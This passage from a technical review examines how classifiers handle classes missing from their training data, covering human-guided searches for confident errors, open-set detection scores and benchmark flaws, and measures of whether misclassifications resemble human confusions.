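| Small white animals | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
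| White animals with whiskers | 5 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Brown animals | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 2.19 | 1.99 |

The next picture comes from the brown animals. The only brown animal checked so far had the correct label, but one check is weak evidence.

The full method also accounts for partitions running out of errors. It weights each past result by the number of inputs left in the partition now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If the partition had nine pictures left then and has three now, the old result counts a third as much as a new one.

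Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with deliberate gaps in the training data.

| Data | Missing from training | Label searched for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Black cats, and dogs of any other color | Cat |
| 10,000 sentences from movie reviews | Some groups of negative sentences | Positive |
| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences | Some groups of sentences | Objective |
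| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Book reviews, as training used only electronics | Positive |

Each search could check up to 20 percent of its inputs. The searches appear to have used the datasets' existing labels instead of human judges.

The researchers measured regret, which is how much less utility a search gains than one that always picks the best partition. Their bandit algorithm had the lowest regret on three datasets, while an existing algorithm did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. On the photographs, the complete method also beat random checks, checking the least confident answers first, and checking the photographs least like the training data. It often checked partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and made fewer checks on white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

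The method works only if errors cluster together and the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that it would otherwise do no better than a blind search. The 65 percent confidence threshold is also low for a two-class classifier, whose confidence can't fall below 50 percent, so some of these "unknown unknowns" would have confidence scores that signal some doubt.

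### Finding the same error again and again

Bansal and Weld object that this utility function rewards a near copy of a known error as much as a new kind of error. Once the bandit algorithm finds a partition full of errors, it can score well by continuing to search there. In their own experiment, a classifier trained without black cats labeled some cats as dogs. Most of the first five errors found by the best bandit strategy were similar-looking tabbies near a cage.

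They propose rewarding errors for how well they represent the rest of the collection. If Q is the set of inputs checked and S is the set of errors among them, the utility is

$$U(Q) = \sum_{x} c(x)\,\max_{q \in S}\,\text{sim}(x, q)$$

The sum covers every input in the search, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and sim(x, q) measures how similar x is to an error q. For each input, only the most similar error found so far counts. If no errors have been found yet, the utility is zero.

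Suppose a classifier labels five pictures of black cats "dog", each with 90 percent confidence. Three of the cats are in cages and two are on sofas. Let the similarity be 1 between a picture and itself, 0.9 between two pictures with the same setting, and 0.1 between pictures with different settings.

| Errors found | Cage 1 | Cage 2 | Cage 3 | Sofa 1 | Sofa 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
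| Cage 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
| Cage 1 and Cage 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.79 |
| Cage 1 and Sofa 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.23 |

If the first error is a cat in a cage, another cat in a cage adds only 0.09, while a cat on a sofa adds 1.53. Lakkaraju and colleagues' utility would be 2 for either pair, ignoring the cost of checking.

Finding the best set of inputs is computationally intractable, even when all the errors are known. Bansal and Weld's algorithm therefore picks one input at a time, scoring each by the estimated chance that the classifier mislabeled it multiplied by the coverage it would add. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as people check other inputs in the same cluster.

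Across versions of the same four datasets, the algorithm's average utility was 24 to 46 percent higher than the bandit's. The algorithm achieved 48 to 74 percent of the utility of a similar search that was given all the errors in advance. The bandit was designed for a different goal, so its lower utility is unsurprising.

More surprisingly, checking the least confident answers first also beat the bandit on this measure. Starting from the classifier's confidence also worked better than assuming that all inputs were equally likely to be errors. So confidence seems to contain some information about where the errors are, even above the 65 percent threshold.

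Coverage also depends on a good measure of similarity. For photographs, Bansal and Weld compared pixels, so two pictures of the same cat in different light might count as different errors. The sum also includes inputs that the classifier labeled correctly, so a picture of a dog adds to the utility if it resembles one of the mislabeled cats.

### When whole classes are missing

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on these and on airplanes, giraffes and clocks, which were entirely missing from its training data. It labeled one airplane "bird" with 99.9 percent confidence. Its average confidence was 78.5 percent when it mislabeled a missing class and 67.8 percent when it mislabeled a known one. Most of the confident errors were labeled "bird" or "train"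 rather than "zebra", which the researchers attribute to zebras' distinctive features.

To find the errors, the researchers took each confidently labeled picture and ranked the other pictures most similar to it, once using the network's features and once using the nouns in captions written by five people. If the two rankings disagreed, the label was suspect. For instance, an airplane might be close to birds against a blue sky in the network's ranking but close to other airplanes in the caption ranking. In each round, they added the 100 most suspect pictures to the training data, with labels taken from the captions, and retrained the classifier.

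Accuracy on all six classes rose from 46 percent to 82 percent by the tenth round. Within two or three rounds, when the training data already included the three new classes, the classifier's confidence in its remaining errors on them had dropped significantly, so some unknown unknowns had become known unknowns.

The evidence that the method finds errors well is weaker. In the first round, 55 of the 100 selected pictures came from missing classes, but so did 51 percent of all the test pictures. A fairer baseline would be a random choice among the confidently labeled pictures, which could contain a smaller share of missing classes. The method of Han and colleagues found more errors than those of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld when each selected the same number of pictures. However, it needs captions for every test picture, about 1,000 per round, before it can select 100. A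 caption that mentions an airplane also shows directly that "bird" is wrong, so comparing the captions with the labels might be simpler.

### Describing what the classifier missed

A list of errors doesn't show what they have in common, so *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) approximates a text classifier with simple rules and asks people for counterexamples. For example, if the rule is that a movie review is positive when it contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad", a worker could respond with "The best part was leaving early". On three datasets from which the researchers had removed a cluster of training texts, the method achieved 32 to 69 percent more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' method.

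Pictures are harder to edit, so Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, ask people to describe them instead. Their system, Scalpel-HS, is for classifiers that identify rooms. Workers do one of two tasks:

- Some list the objects, and the relations between them, that a classifier should use to recognize the room. They rate the relevance of each from 1 to 20 and pick the smallest set that would be enough.
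- Others look at a saliency map of the classifier's answer. They name the highlighted objects and rate them on the same scale.

In one example, a classifier labeled a kitchen "conference room". It had missed the microwave, oven, counter and sink, and relied on a chair and the ceiling. The system then looks for other confidently labeled pictures in the same partition, which may have the same error.

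To test it, the researchers created gaps in the context around known classes. They removed kitchens with ovens from the training data, for example, so the classifier couldn't learn that ovens are a sign of kitchens. In another case, they kept beds only in pictures of bedrooms, so that it would rely too much on beds. Workers described 300 pictures from each of two test collections. These are the results for one classifier and one collection:

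| Cause of error | Method | Flagged pictures that were errors | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a misleading object | Bandit | 62.9% | 37.8% |
| Relied on a misleading object | Scalpel-HS | 85.5% | 52.2% |
| Missed a relevant object | Bandit | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| Missed a relevant object | Scalpel-HS | 71.1% | 52.5% |

The bandit still found more of the errors caused by missed objects, although more of its flags were false alarms. Asking workers what the classifier should have used improved both measures by only about 5 percent over the saliency maps alone. Asking may mainly help by giving a clearer explanation. The saliency maps should also be read with some caution, since Booth and colleagues found one that barely highlighted the cone responsible for an error.

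### Using language models to propose explanations

More recent work uses language models for some of this reasoning. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They studied text classifiers, such as those that label movie reviews as positive or negative. To produce more errors, they used software to make small changes to the texts, such as replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless".

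A person or GPT-3.5 proposed a reason for an error, used it to think of a different weakness that the classifier might have, and wrote new examples of both. The researchers added these examples to the training data. GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22.4 percent on average, compared with 15.8 percent for people's, and cost $46 instead of $1,072.

People did better than GPT-3.5 on some tasks. When one classifier had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, examples from people reduced its confident errors from 952 to 418, while those from GPT-3.5 reduced them only to 851. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. But several participants misunderstood a less familiar task, and in one test their examples increased the errors from 1,923 to 2,028. Current language models are far more capable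 than GPT-3.5, so they would probably compare better with people.

Retraining a classifier on extra examples can reduce its errors even if the explanation for those errors was wrong. In a separate test, Lippmann and colleagues removed reviews containing certain words, described the resulting gaps themselves and had ChatGPT write examples to fill them. Confident errors fell by 74 to 81 percent. They also fell by 55 percent for a classifier with no deliberate gap, so much of the improvement may not have come from filling the gaps. The researchers already knew what was missing, so this didn't test whether they could discover a gap.

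People can also check whether errors belong together. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of toxic comments, which may do badly on comments about a particular group of people. An algorithm selects errors that might share a pattern, and a person confirms whether they do. For several patterns, the method achieved competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the available labels.

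Automatic explanations can miss important failures. *GH-ESD* (2025), which uses hypotheses to group the errors of vision models, warns that these hypotheses may be incomplete and that a test set may contain too few examples of some failures. It concludes that people will probably have to stay closely involved.

A language model can suggest things that the test set lacks. To find failures in image generators, *FailureAtlas* (2025) uses a language model to start a list of objects and attributes, then adds more from existing datasets. The final list has 758 objects and 437 attributes, which give more than 331,000 pairs to test. A similar list could help find classes missing from a classifier's training data. For example, the makers of a mushroom app could ask a language model for poisonous species that resemble the ones in the app, collect photographs of them, and have an expert check the labels.

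### What the judges recorded

These methods cover different kinds of gap, and only one of the experiments removed whole classes.

| Method | What was missing | What people recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Attenberg and colleagues | Nothing on purpose; probably rare subclasses | Whether the label was wrong |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Subclasses; for Amazon, a whole type of product | The true label |
| Bansal and Weld | The same kinds of gap | The true label |
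| Vandenhof and Law | A cluster of texts, similar to a subclass | The true label, or an edited text |
| Han and colleagues | Whole classes | Captions |
| Sharifi Noorian and colleagues | Context | Relevant objects, with ratings |
| Lippmann and colleagues | Nothing on purpose in the main test; groups of reviews in the other | Possible reasons for the error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not specified; the errors concern subclasses | Whether errors share a pattern |

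None of these judges recorded whether an error was understandable. The relevance ratings in Scalpel-HS come closest, but they seem to measure relevance to the true scene rather than to the wrong label. In one case, the classifier labeled a hospital room "bathroom" because of a sink and a counter. A worker might give the sink a low rating for recognizing a hospital room and still consider "bathroom" an easy mistake.

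## Scoring whether the classifier can tell that a class is missing

Since no person checks each new photograph an app receives, its developers can have it compute a score for each one and refuse to answer when the score is too low. To test a score, researchers show the classifier pictures from both known and missing classes and check whether those from known classes score higher.

### Two scores and two ways to grade them

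The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The maximum logit score (MLS) skips softmax and uses the largest logit:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_k z_k(x)$$

The known object with logits 12, 3 and 1 and the missing-class object with logits 6, 1 and 0 had almost the same confidence, but their maximum logit scores, 12 and 6, are much easier to tell apart.

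The usual way to grade a score is AUROC, the chance that a random known-class picture scores higher than a random missing-class one. Suppose three known pictures have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two missing-class pictures have 0.97 and 0.70. That gives six pairs to compare.

| Known picture | Against 0.97 | Against 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Higher | Higher |
| 0.95 | Lower | Higher |
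| 0.80 | Lower | Higher |

The known picture scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 67 percent.

The other common measure is the false-acceptance rate. Researchers set the threshold so that the classifier accepts a fixed share of known pictures, usually 95 percent, and measure what share of missing-class pictures it also accepts. In the example, a threshold of 0.80 accepts all three known pictures and one of the two missing-class ones, for a false-acceptance rate of 50 percent. A threshold of 0.98 would reject both missing-class pictures, but also two of the three known ones.

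It is unclear which of the two scores is better in general. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that scores sensitive to the size of the features, including the maximum logit, tended to do best on standard sets of small images. But when Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, tested three ImageNet networks on missing classes close to the known ones, the maximum logit's AUROC was 5.2 points lower than confidence's for one network, 1.1 points lower for another and 0.4 points higher for the third.

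### How a high AUROC can hide confident errors

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every known picture has a confidence above 99.9 percent and every missing-class picture has one between 99 and 99.9 percent, the AUROC is 100 percent. Developers could separate the two groups with a threshold of 99.9 percent. But a forager who photographs a death cap and sees the label "field mushroom, 99.5 percent" gets no warning.

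Errors are harder to remove if some missing-class pictures score like known ones. Suppose 80 percent of missing-class pictures score below every known picture, and the other 20 percent have the same spread of scores as the known pictures. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 percent. If the classifier is over 99 percent confident about nearly all known pictures, it is also that confident about nearly all of the second group. Any threshold that rejects part of that group also rejects the same share of known pictures.

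Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured something similar with 100 known and 100 missing bird species. Confidence had an AUROC of 85.2 percent, and at the default threshold the classifier accepted only 16.3 percent of the missing-class pictures. But among missing-class pictures with at least 90 percent confidence, it accepted 44.2 percent. Because it rejected the rest of that group, the threshold must have been above 90 percent, so every picture it accepted had at least 90 percent confidence. The classifier was therefore at least 90 percent confident about roughly 37 percent of all the missing-class pictures (16.3 divided by 44.2).

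Neither measure accounts for how common missing classes are. Suppose a mushroom app accepts 95 percent of photographs of known species and 46 percent of photographs of missing ones. If 200 of every 1,000 photographs show missing species, the app answers for 760 photographs of known species and 92 of missing ones, so about 11 percent of its answers are for missing species. If only 20 of every 1,000 photographs show missing species, the figure is about 1 percent.

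AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier labels known pictures correctly. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the open-set classification rate. This compares the share of known pictures that a classifier both accepts and labels correctly with the share of missing-class pictures it accepts.

### Missing species at seven distances

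Missing classes differ a lot in how hard they are to detect. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species from iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained all the networks from scratch, so that no earlier training could have included the missing species.

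The researchers grouped the missing species by semantic distance, which they measured in "hops" up the tree of life. The number of hops is the number of levels from a missing species up to the first group that also contains a known species.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a known species | Missing species, bird test | Missing species, insect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 | 505 |
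| 2 | Family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | None of these (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

At one hop, the maximum logit of a single network had an average AUROC of 68.0 percent for birds and 75.3 percent for insects. Guessing would give 50 percent. Combining five networks raised these figures to only 70.1 and 78.0 percent.

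Detection generally improved with distance in the tree of life, but it got worse between six and seven hops, where the missing species were plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. The networks trained on those backgrounds, so a picture of a plant may activate familiar features even though no label fits it. Distance in the tree is therefore only a rough guide to how unfamiliar a picture is to a network.

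The best score also depended on the distance. The maximum logit did best up to six hops. At seven hops, the amount of disagreement among five separately trained networks was a better score.

More detailed labels helped at every distance the researchers compared. For example, when the missing birds came from new genera, networks trained on genus labels scored 76.0 percent, and networks trained on species labels scored higher. This may be partly because the species-trained networks were also more accurate on known classes.

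Lang and colleagues call the difficulty with close relatives the "familiarity trap". A missing species in a known genus shares so many features with its relatives, such as beak shape or wing pattern, that a network can confidently label it as one of them. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this mistake.

The researchers tried to weaken the trap by discouraging the network from using features that related species share. They added extra outputs that tried to predict broader groups, such as the genus and family, from the network's features. Training improved these outputs as usual, but it adjusted the features to make their task harder. For the features, the loss was

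$$L = L_{\text{species}} - \lambda\,(L_{\text{genus}} + L_{\text{family}} + \dots)$$

The minus sign rewards features that are good for naming the species but bad for naming the broader groups, and λ sets how strongly. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with a plus sign, which encourages shared features. These are the results at one hop. The last two columns give a related measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR).

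| Training | AUROC, birds | AUROC, insects | AUPR, birds | AUPR, insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 75.3% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Encourages shared features | 69.3% | 76.6% | 65.9% | 74.9% |
| Discourages shared features | 69.9% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.9% |

Discouraging shared features raised the AUROC by 1.9 points for birds and 1.3 for insects, but consistently made distant classes harder to detect. The reason for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself, because encouraging shared features, the opposite treatment, raised the AUROC as much for insects and almost as much for birds. The AUPR for birds is better evidence that discouraging shared features helps. Discouraging them also moved the average features of the missing species away from those of their closest known relatives, as the researchers had intended.

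The method needs a tree of categories, which many datasets lack. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) works without one by varying how strongly training pulls each picture toward the center of its class, with a weaker pull for pictures that already stand out clearly from other classes. This improved AUROC and accuracy on closely related classes by up to 4.7 percent.

### The most understandable errors can be the hardest to detect

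Many people would mistake a bird for another species in its genus, but few would mistake it for a mushroom. The bird tests suggest that confusion between related species is the harder error to catch, because close relatives get scores similar to those of known species. This is an inference from the distances, since Lang and colleagues did not report which wrong labels the birds got.

If it is right, a threshold removes absurd errors more easily than understandable ones. The remaining errors would then look more reasonable on average, even though the classifier had not changed. For a mushroom app, they could also be the most dangerous, since foragers are unlikely to question a plausible label.

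For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs from 64 classes that are missing from the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested a vision transformer, a common type of network, with the best score they found for it, which is based on the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a picture's features are from the average for each known class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of pictures from known classes, pictures from some of the missing classes also passed almost every time.

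| Missing class | False-acceptance rate | Common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The researchers think people would also find the seal and the spider hard, but the foods more obvious. A person who had to pick one of the 1,000 labels for a donut might well choose "bagel" while knowing it was wrong. Whether people would choose the same label as the classifier is therefore a separate question from whether they would notice that no label fits. Detection scores concern only the second question, and measuring the first takes different methods.

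The network failed on fur seals even though the pictures contain enough information to identify most of them. A similar network trained on a larger set of classes, including fur seals, correctly identified 92 percent of the Galápagos fur seals and called only 6 percent of them sea lions.

### How benchmarks mislead

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO because many of the "missing-class" pictures in earlier tests show known classes. They inspected 400 random pictures from each of several popular test sets and found known ImageNet classes in 59.5 percent of those from Places, 41.6 percent from SSB-hard and 20.2 percent from ImageNet-O.

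Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. Places has a class called "hayfield", and "hay" is a known ImageNet class. In other cases, a known object is in the background. One picture of a flying fox, a large bat, also shows oranges, which are a known class. The vision transformer recognized the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly labeled the picture "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, so it counted as a success.

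Removing such pictures more than halved the false-acceptance rate in some cases. The overlap can also change which method looks best. Of the six detection methods that *ClusterMine* (2025) compares, MCM came first on Places but last on NINCOv2, which has almost no overlap with the known classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues filled ImageNet-O with pictures that ResNet-50 had mislabeled with high confidence. That network was therefore bound to do badly, and comparing it with newer networks on these pictures is unfair to it. Its AUPR was 16.2 percent, slightly below the 16.7 percent expected from guessing. The pictures were also hard for networks that had played no part in the selection, which shows that different networks share weaknesses. The larger ResNet-152, for example, reached only 18.0 percent.

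A third problem is that a network's pretraining may have included the supposedly missing classes. Lang and colleagues note that ImageNet contains 269 categories of wild animals that may overlap with the species in iNat2021. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for models trained on the larger ImageNet collection that its pictures come from.

The measured effect is smaller than that warning suggests. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on about 21,000 ImageNet classes before training it on the usual 1,000, its AUPR on ImageNet-O rose only from 16.2 to 21.9 percent. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that such pretraining did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes it had included than with the others. Both experiments ended with training on the 1,000 known classes alone. A network that kept all its original labels would probably do much better on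 the test.

Detectors can also learn to recognize a dataset rather than novelty. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, studied detectors fitted using examples of missing classes. Such detectors are usually tested on other pictures from the same dataset. Lee and Kang instead fitted them on several datasets and tested them on one that had not been used for fitting. With ImageNet as the known classes, the AUROC of one simple fitted detector fell from 98.9 percent in the usual test to 91.7 percent in the new one. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5 to 74.7 percent, below the 80.8 percent of a score that needed no fitting. The common practice of choosing a single number on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

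This matches earlier findings about training with extra classes. Wang, Vaze and Han found that one such method was nearly perfect on small standard tests but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of its success to the similarity between the extra pictures used for training and the pictures of missing classes used for testing. Bisgin and colleagues found that most methods did well on the extra classes from training but tended to do poorly on classes that were not in training at all.

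A score that works well on photographs can still fail on much simpler inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested solid black, white and gray pictures, which a broken camera might produce. For ConvNeXt, another widely used network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every one, while plain confidence rejected them all.

### Current results on closely related classes

The best recent methods still struggle with missing classes that resemble known ones. In November 2026, Shin and Kim tested 18 existing scores on three ImageNet networks, with and without a new add-on called PLUS. For each known class, PLUS selects 16 directions in feature space that are especially active for that class. It then measures how unusual a picture is along the directions for its predicted class and adds this measure to the existing score.

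PLUS improved detection of close classes in every combination of score and network tested. For each network, the table shows the best result from any score, with or without PLUS. The close classes come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the distant ones from three other datasets.

| Network | AUROC, close | False acceptance, close | AUROC, distant | False acceptance, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.5% | 63.2% | 93.3% | 24.9% |
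| ResNet-50 | 81.3% | 61.3% | 95.7% | 18.6% |
| Swin-T | 81.6% | 60.8% | 94.0% | 24.0% |

Even the best combinations accept more than 60 percent of the pictures from missing classes that are close to known ones. Shin and Kim also attribute this to the features that these missing classes share with the known ones.

Detectors are probably somewhat better than their scores on SSB-hard suggest, because 41.6 percent of its pictures contain known objects. If those pictures scored like ordinary known pictures, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79 percent (0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5). Real scores can exceed this because objects in the background are harder to recognize.

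Results on NINCO alone avoid most of this problem. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports separate results for NINCO and SSB-hard. A variant of the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 87.3 percent on NINCO and 72.9 percent on SSB-hard, with false-acceptance rates of 46.2 and 84.5 percent. The overlap probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because the score still accepts almost half of the pictures in NINCO, which was carefully checked.

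In May 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that stronger networks can make the problem worse. They trained simple classifiers on the features of two networks, ResNet-50 and the stronger DINOv2, to recognize 50 types of aircraft, with another 50 types missing from the training data. Switching from ResNet-50 to DINOv2 raised the share of pictures of known types that the classifier accepted and labeled correctly from 10.1 to 49.5 percent. But among pictures of missing types that the classifier labeled with at least 90 percent confidence, the share it accepted also rose, from 48.4 to 86.9 percent.

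These percentages leave out missing-class pictures that the classifiers labeled less confidently, and the classifiers had different thresholds. When Chen and colleagues made the DINOv2 classifier strict enough to reject 69.8 percent of known pictures, it accepted only 32.6 percent of the confident missing-class ones. It still labeled 29.5 percent of known pictures correctly, so it did better than the ResNet-50 classifier on both measures. The fairest reading is that a stronger network can produce more confident errors at the default threshold, not that its features are worse for detecting missing classes.

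The paper's own method, EGUR-A, checks whether a picture is close enough to training examples of the predicted class and whether it fits the general pattern of known pictures. At the same strict setting, it reduced the share of unknown aircraft accepted from 32.6 to 7.1 percent, and the share of unknown birds accepted from 26.1 to 19.8 percent. But it also rejected large shares of the known pictures, 41.1 percent of birds and 69.8 percent of aircraft.

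Other results suggest that larger networks help but that close classes remain difficult. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 98.4 percent for a small version of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and 99.4 percent for a large one. The small version already scored close to 100 percent on most of the nine comparisons, so they leave little room to measure progress on hard cases. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) found that most competing methods struggled on SSB-hard even with DINOv2.

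### When a class is missing only from the list of labels

Vision-language models change what it means for a class to be missing. CLIP, a well-known example, trained on pictures with captions and has no fixed set of labels. To use it as a classifier, developers write a list of labels. The model turns the picture and each label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the picture's. MCM, the method that came first on Places, applies softmax to these similarities and uses the largest result as its score:

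$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp(\cos(v_x, t_k)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(v_x, t_j)/T)}$$

Here v_x is the vector for the picture, t_k is the vector for label k, and T is a temperature. If "death cap" isn't on the list of labels, a picture of a death cap still gets one of the other labels, as it would from an ordinary classifier.

However, the model may have trained on many pictures of death caps with captions that named them. The class is then missing from the list of labels but not from the training data, and developers can fix the error by adding "death cap" to the list. They still have to notice that the label is missing, but unlike the developers of an ordinary classifier, they don't need to collect new photographs or train the model further.

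In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP without further training was worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers at detecting NINCO's missing classes. More recent results are better. *ClusterMine*, which finds relevant concepts in large collections of text, reports an AUROC of 95.9 percent on NINCOv2, compared with 92.5 percent for MCM. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard, the figures were 86.0 and 79.7 percent. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also improved on MCM, by 2.65 points of AUROC with a large version of CLIP.

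In these tests, a class is missing if it isn't on the list of labels. A high AUROC therefore shows that a model can tell when the list lacks a suitable answer, perhaps because it has learned what the object is. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a kind of object that was also missing from its training data. To test that, researchers would have to remove every picture of a class from the training data, including pictures whose captions don't mention it, and retrain the model.

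## Scoring whether a confusion is human-like

To decide whether people would choose the same wrong label as a classifier, researchers often look at a few errors and call them intuitive or unintuitive. Calling an error "intuitive" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "intuitive"

A wrong label can be scored as human-like because it is close in meaning to the right one, because it suits the way the object looks, or because it is the label people choose when they see the same picture and the same list of labels. A label can pass one of these tests and fail another.

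A classifier labeled chunky shoes "bag". Shoes are footwear and bags are containers, so they are far apart in meaning, but in a tiny gray picture a thick shoe can have much the same outline as a handbag. Booth and colleagues called this error less intuitive. They seem to have judged it by meaning, whereas for digits they considered what a person might do.

That classifier had trained on shoes. Suppose instead that the training data had no footwear, and the remaining labels were T-shirt, trousers, pullover, dress, coat, shirt and bag. We might label a shoe as one of the garments because people wear both, or as a bag because the outlines are similar. People could plausibly be split, but we would have to ask them to find out.

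Only the third test directly measures whether a confusion is human-like. The other two, which score similarity in meaning and in appearance, predict what people would choose, and either can be wrong.

### Distance in a category tree

Closeness in meaning is the cheapest of the three to score. WordNet, a large database of English words, arranges nouns in a tree, with broad concepts near the root and specific ones at the ends of the branches. A common score, path similarity, is

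$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1 + d}$$

where d is the number of steps between two words along the tree. If "automobile" and "truck" both sit directly below "motor vehicle", they are two steps apart and their similarity is 1/3. Two words that are nine steps apart have a similarity of 1/10.

Scoring a confusion by how close the two classes are in a category tree needs no human participants, but it gives every picture of a class the same score. "Truck" scores the same for a sports car as for a delivery van. A tree can also group classes by biology where people would go by appearance. Dolphins are mammals, so such a tree puts them closer to cows than to sharks, but if "dolphin" were missing from the list, most people would probably choose "shark" over "cow".

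### Comparing confusion matrices

Another approach is to compare the labels people give to each class with the classifier's. In a confusion matrix with a row for each true class, every prediction in a missing class's row is an error.

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) had eight people and several networks label blurred or noisy pictures, choosing from the same eight animal labels. They then subtracted a network's confusion matrix from a human one to find which confusions were more common in one than in the other. At high distortion, a network that had not been trained on distorted pictures tended to give the same label whatever the picture showed. A network that had been trained on them had a confusion matrix more like the human one.

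Researchers can also correlate the two matrices. Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles labels 80 percent of automobile pictures "truck" and 20 percent "ship", while people choose "truck" for 70 percent and "ship" for 30 percent. Across the nine available labels, the correlation between these two rows is 0.99.

Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show whether the classifier and people choose "ship" for the same pictures. With these percentages, they could agree on anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of the pictures without changing the correlation. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) criticize confusion matrices in *Beyond accuracy* because pooling the pictures discards crucial information.

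They also note that correlation is a poor measure of agreement. For example, if a classifier followed the human percentages half the time and picked one of the nine labels at random the other half, its row would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the human row.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes class-level error similarity, which avoids the second problem. This measure removes the correct answers from each matrix and compares the remaining percentages directly. People and the classifier don't need to see the same pictures, so researchers can use it on old experiments for which only the matrices survive. But it also pools the pictures, so it can't detect whether people and the classifier make the same errors on the same pictures.

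### Comparing answers picture by picture

To compare individual pictures, researchers need several human answers for each one. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection of such answers, CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. It contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, about 51 per picture. Each person chose among the ten CIFAR-10 labels, whose positions on the screen varied between participants.

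Peterson and colleagues compare the human percentages for a picture, h_k, with a classifier's probabilities, p_k, using cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_k h_k \log p_k$$

If people split 70 to 30 between "truck" and "ship" on a picture, the lowest possible score is 0.61. A classifier with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent gets 0.64, which is almost as good. One with 99.9 percent for "truck" and 0.1 percent for "ship" gets 2.07, although it gives the same label. For missing classes, where confidence is often too high, a bad score may therefore reflect overconfidence more than a strange choice of label. Peterson and colleagues also use a simpler measure, second-best accuracy, which is based on a classifier's second choice.

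CIFAR-10H can't directly show what people would call an automobile if "automobile" were missing from the choices, because the people labeling the pictures had that option. Most people gave the expected answer for most pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more than 80 percent of the pictures score below 0.1 on a measure of uncertainty in the human labels.

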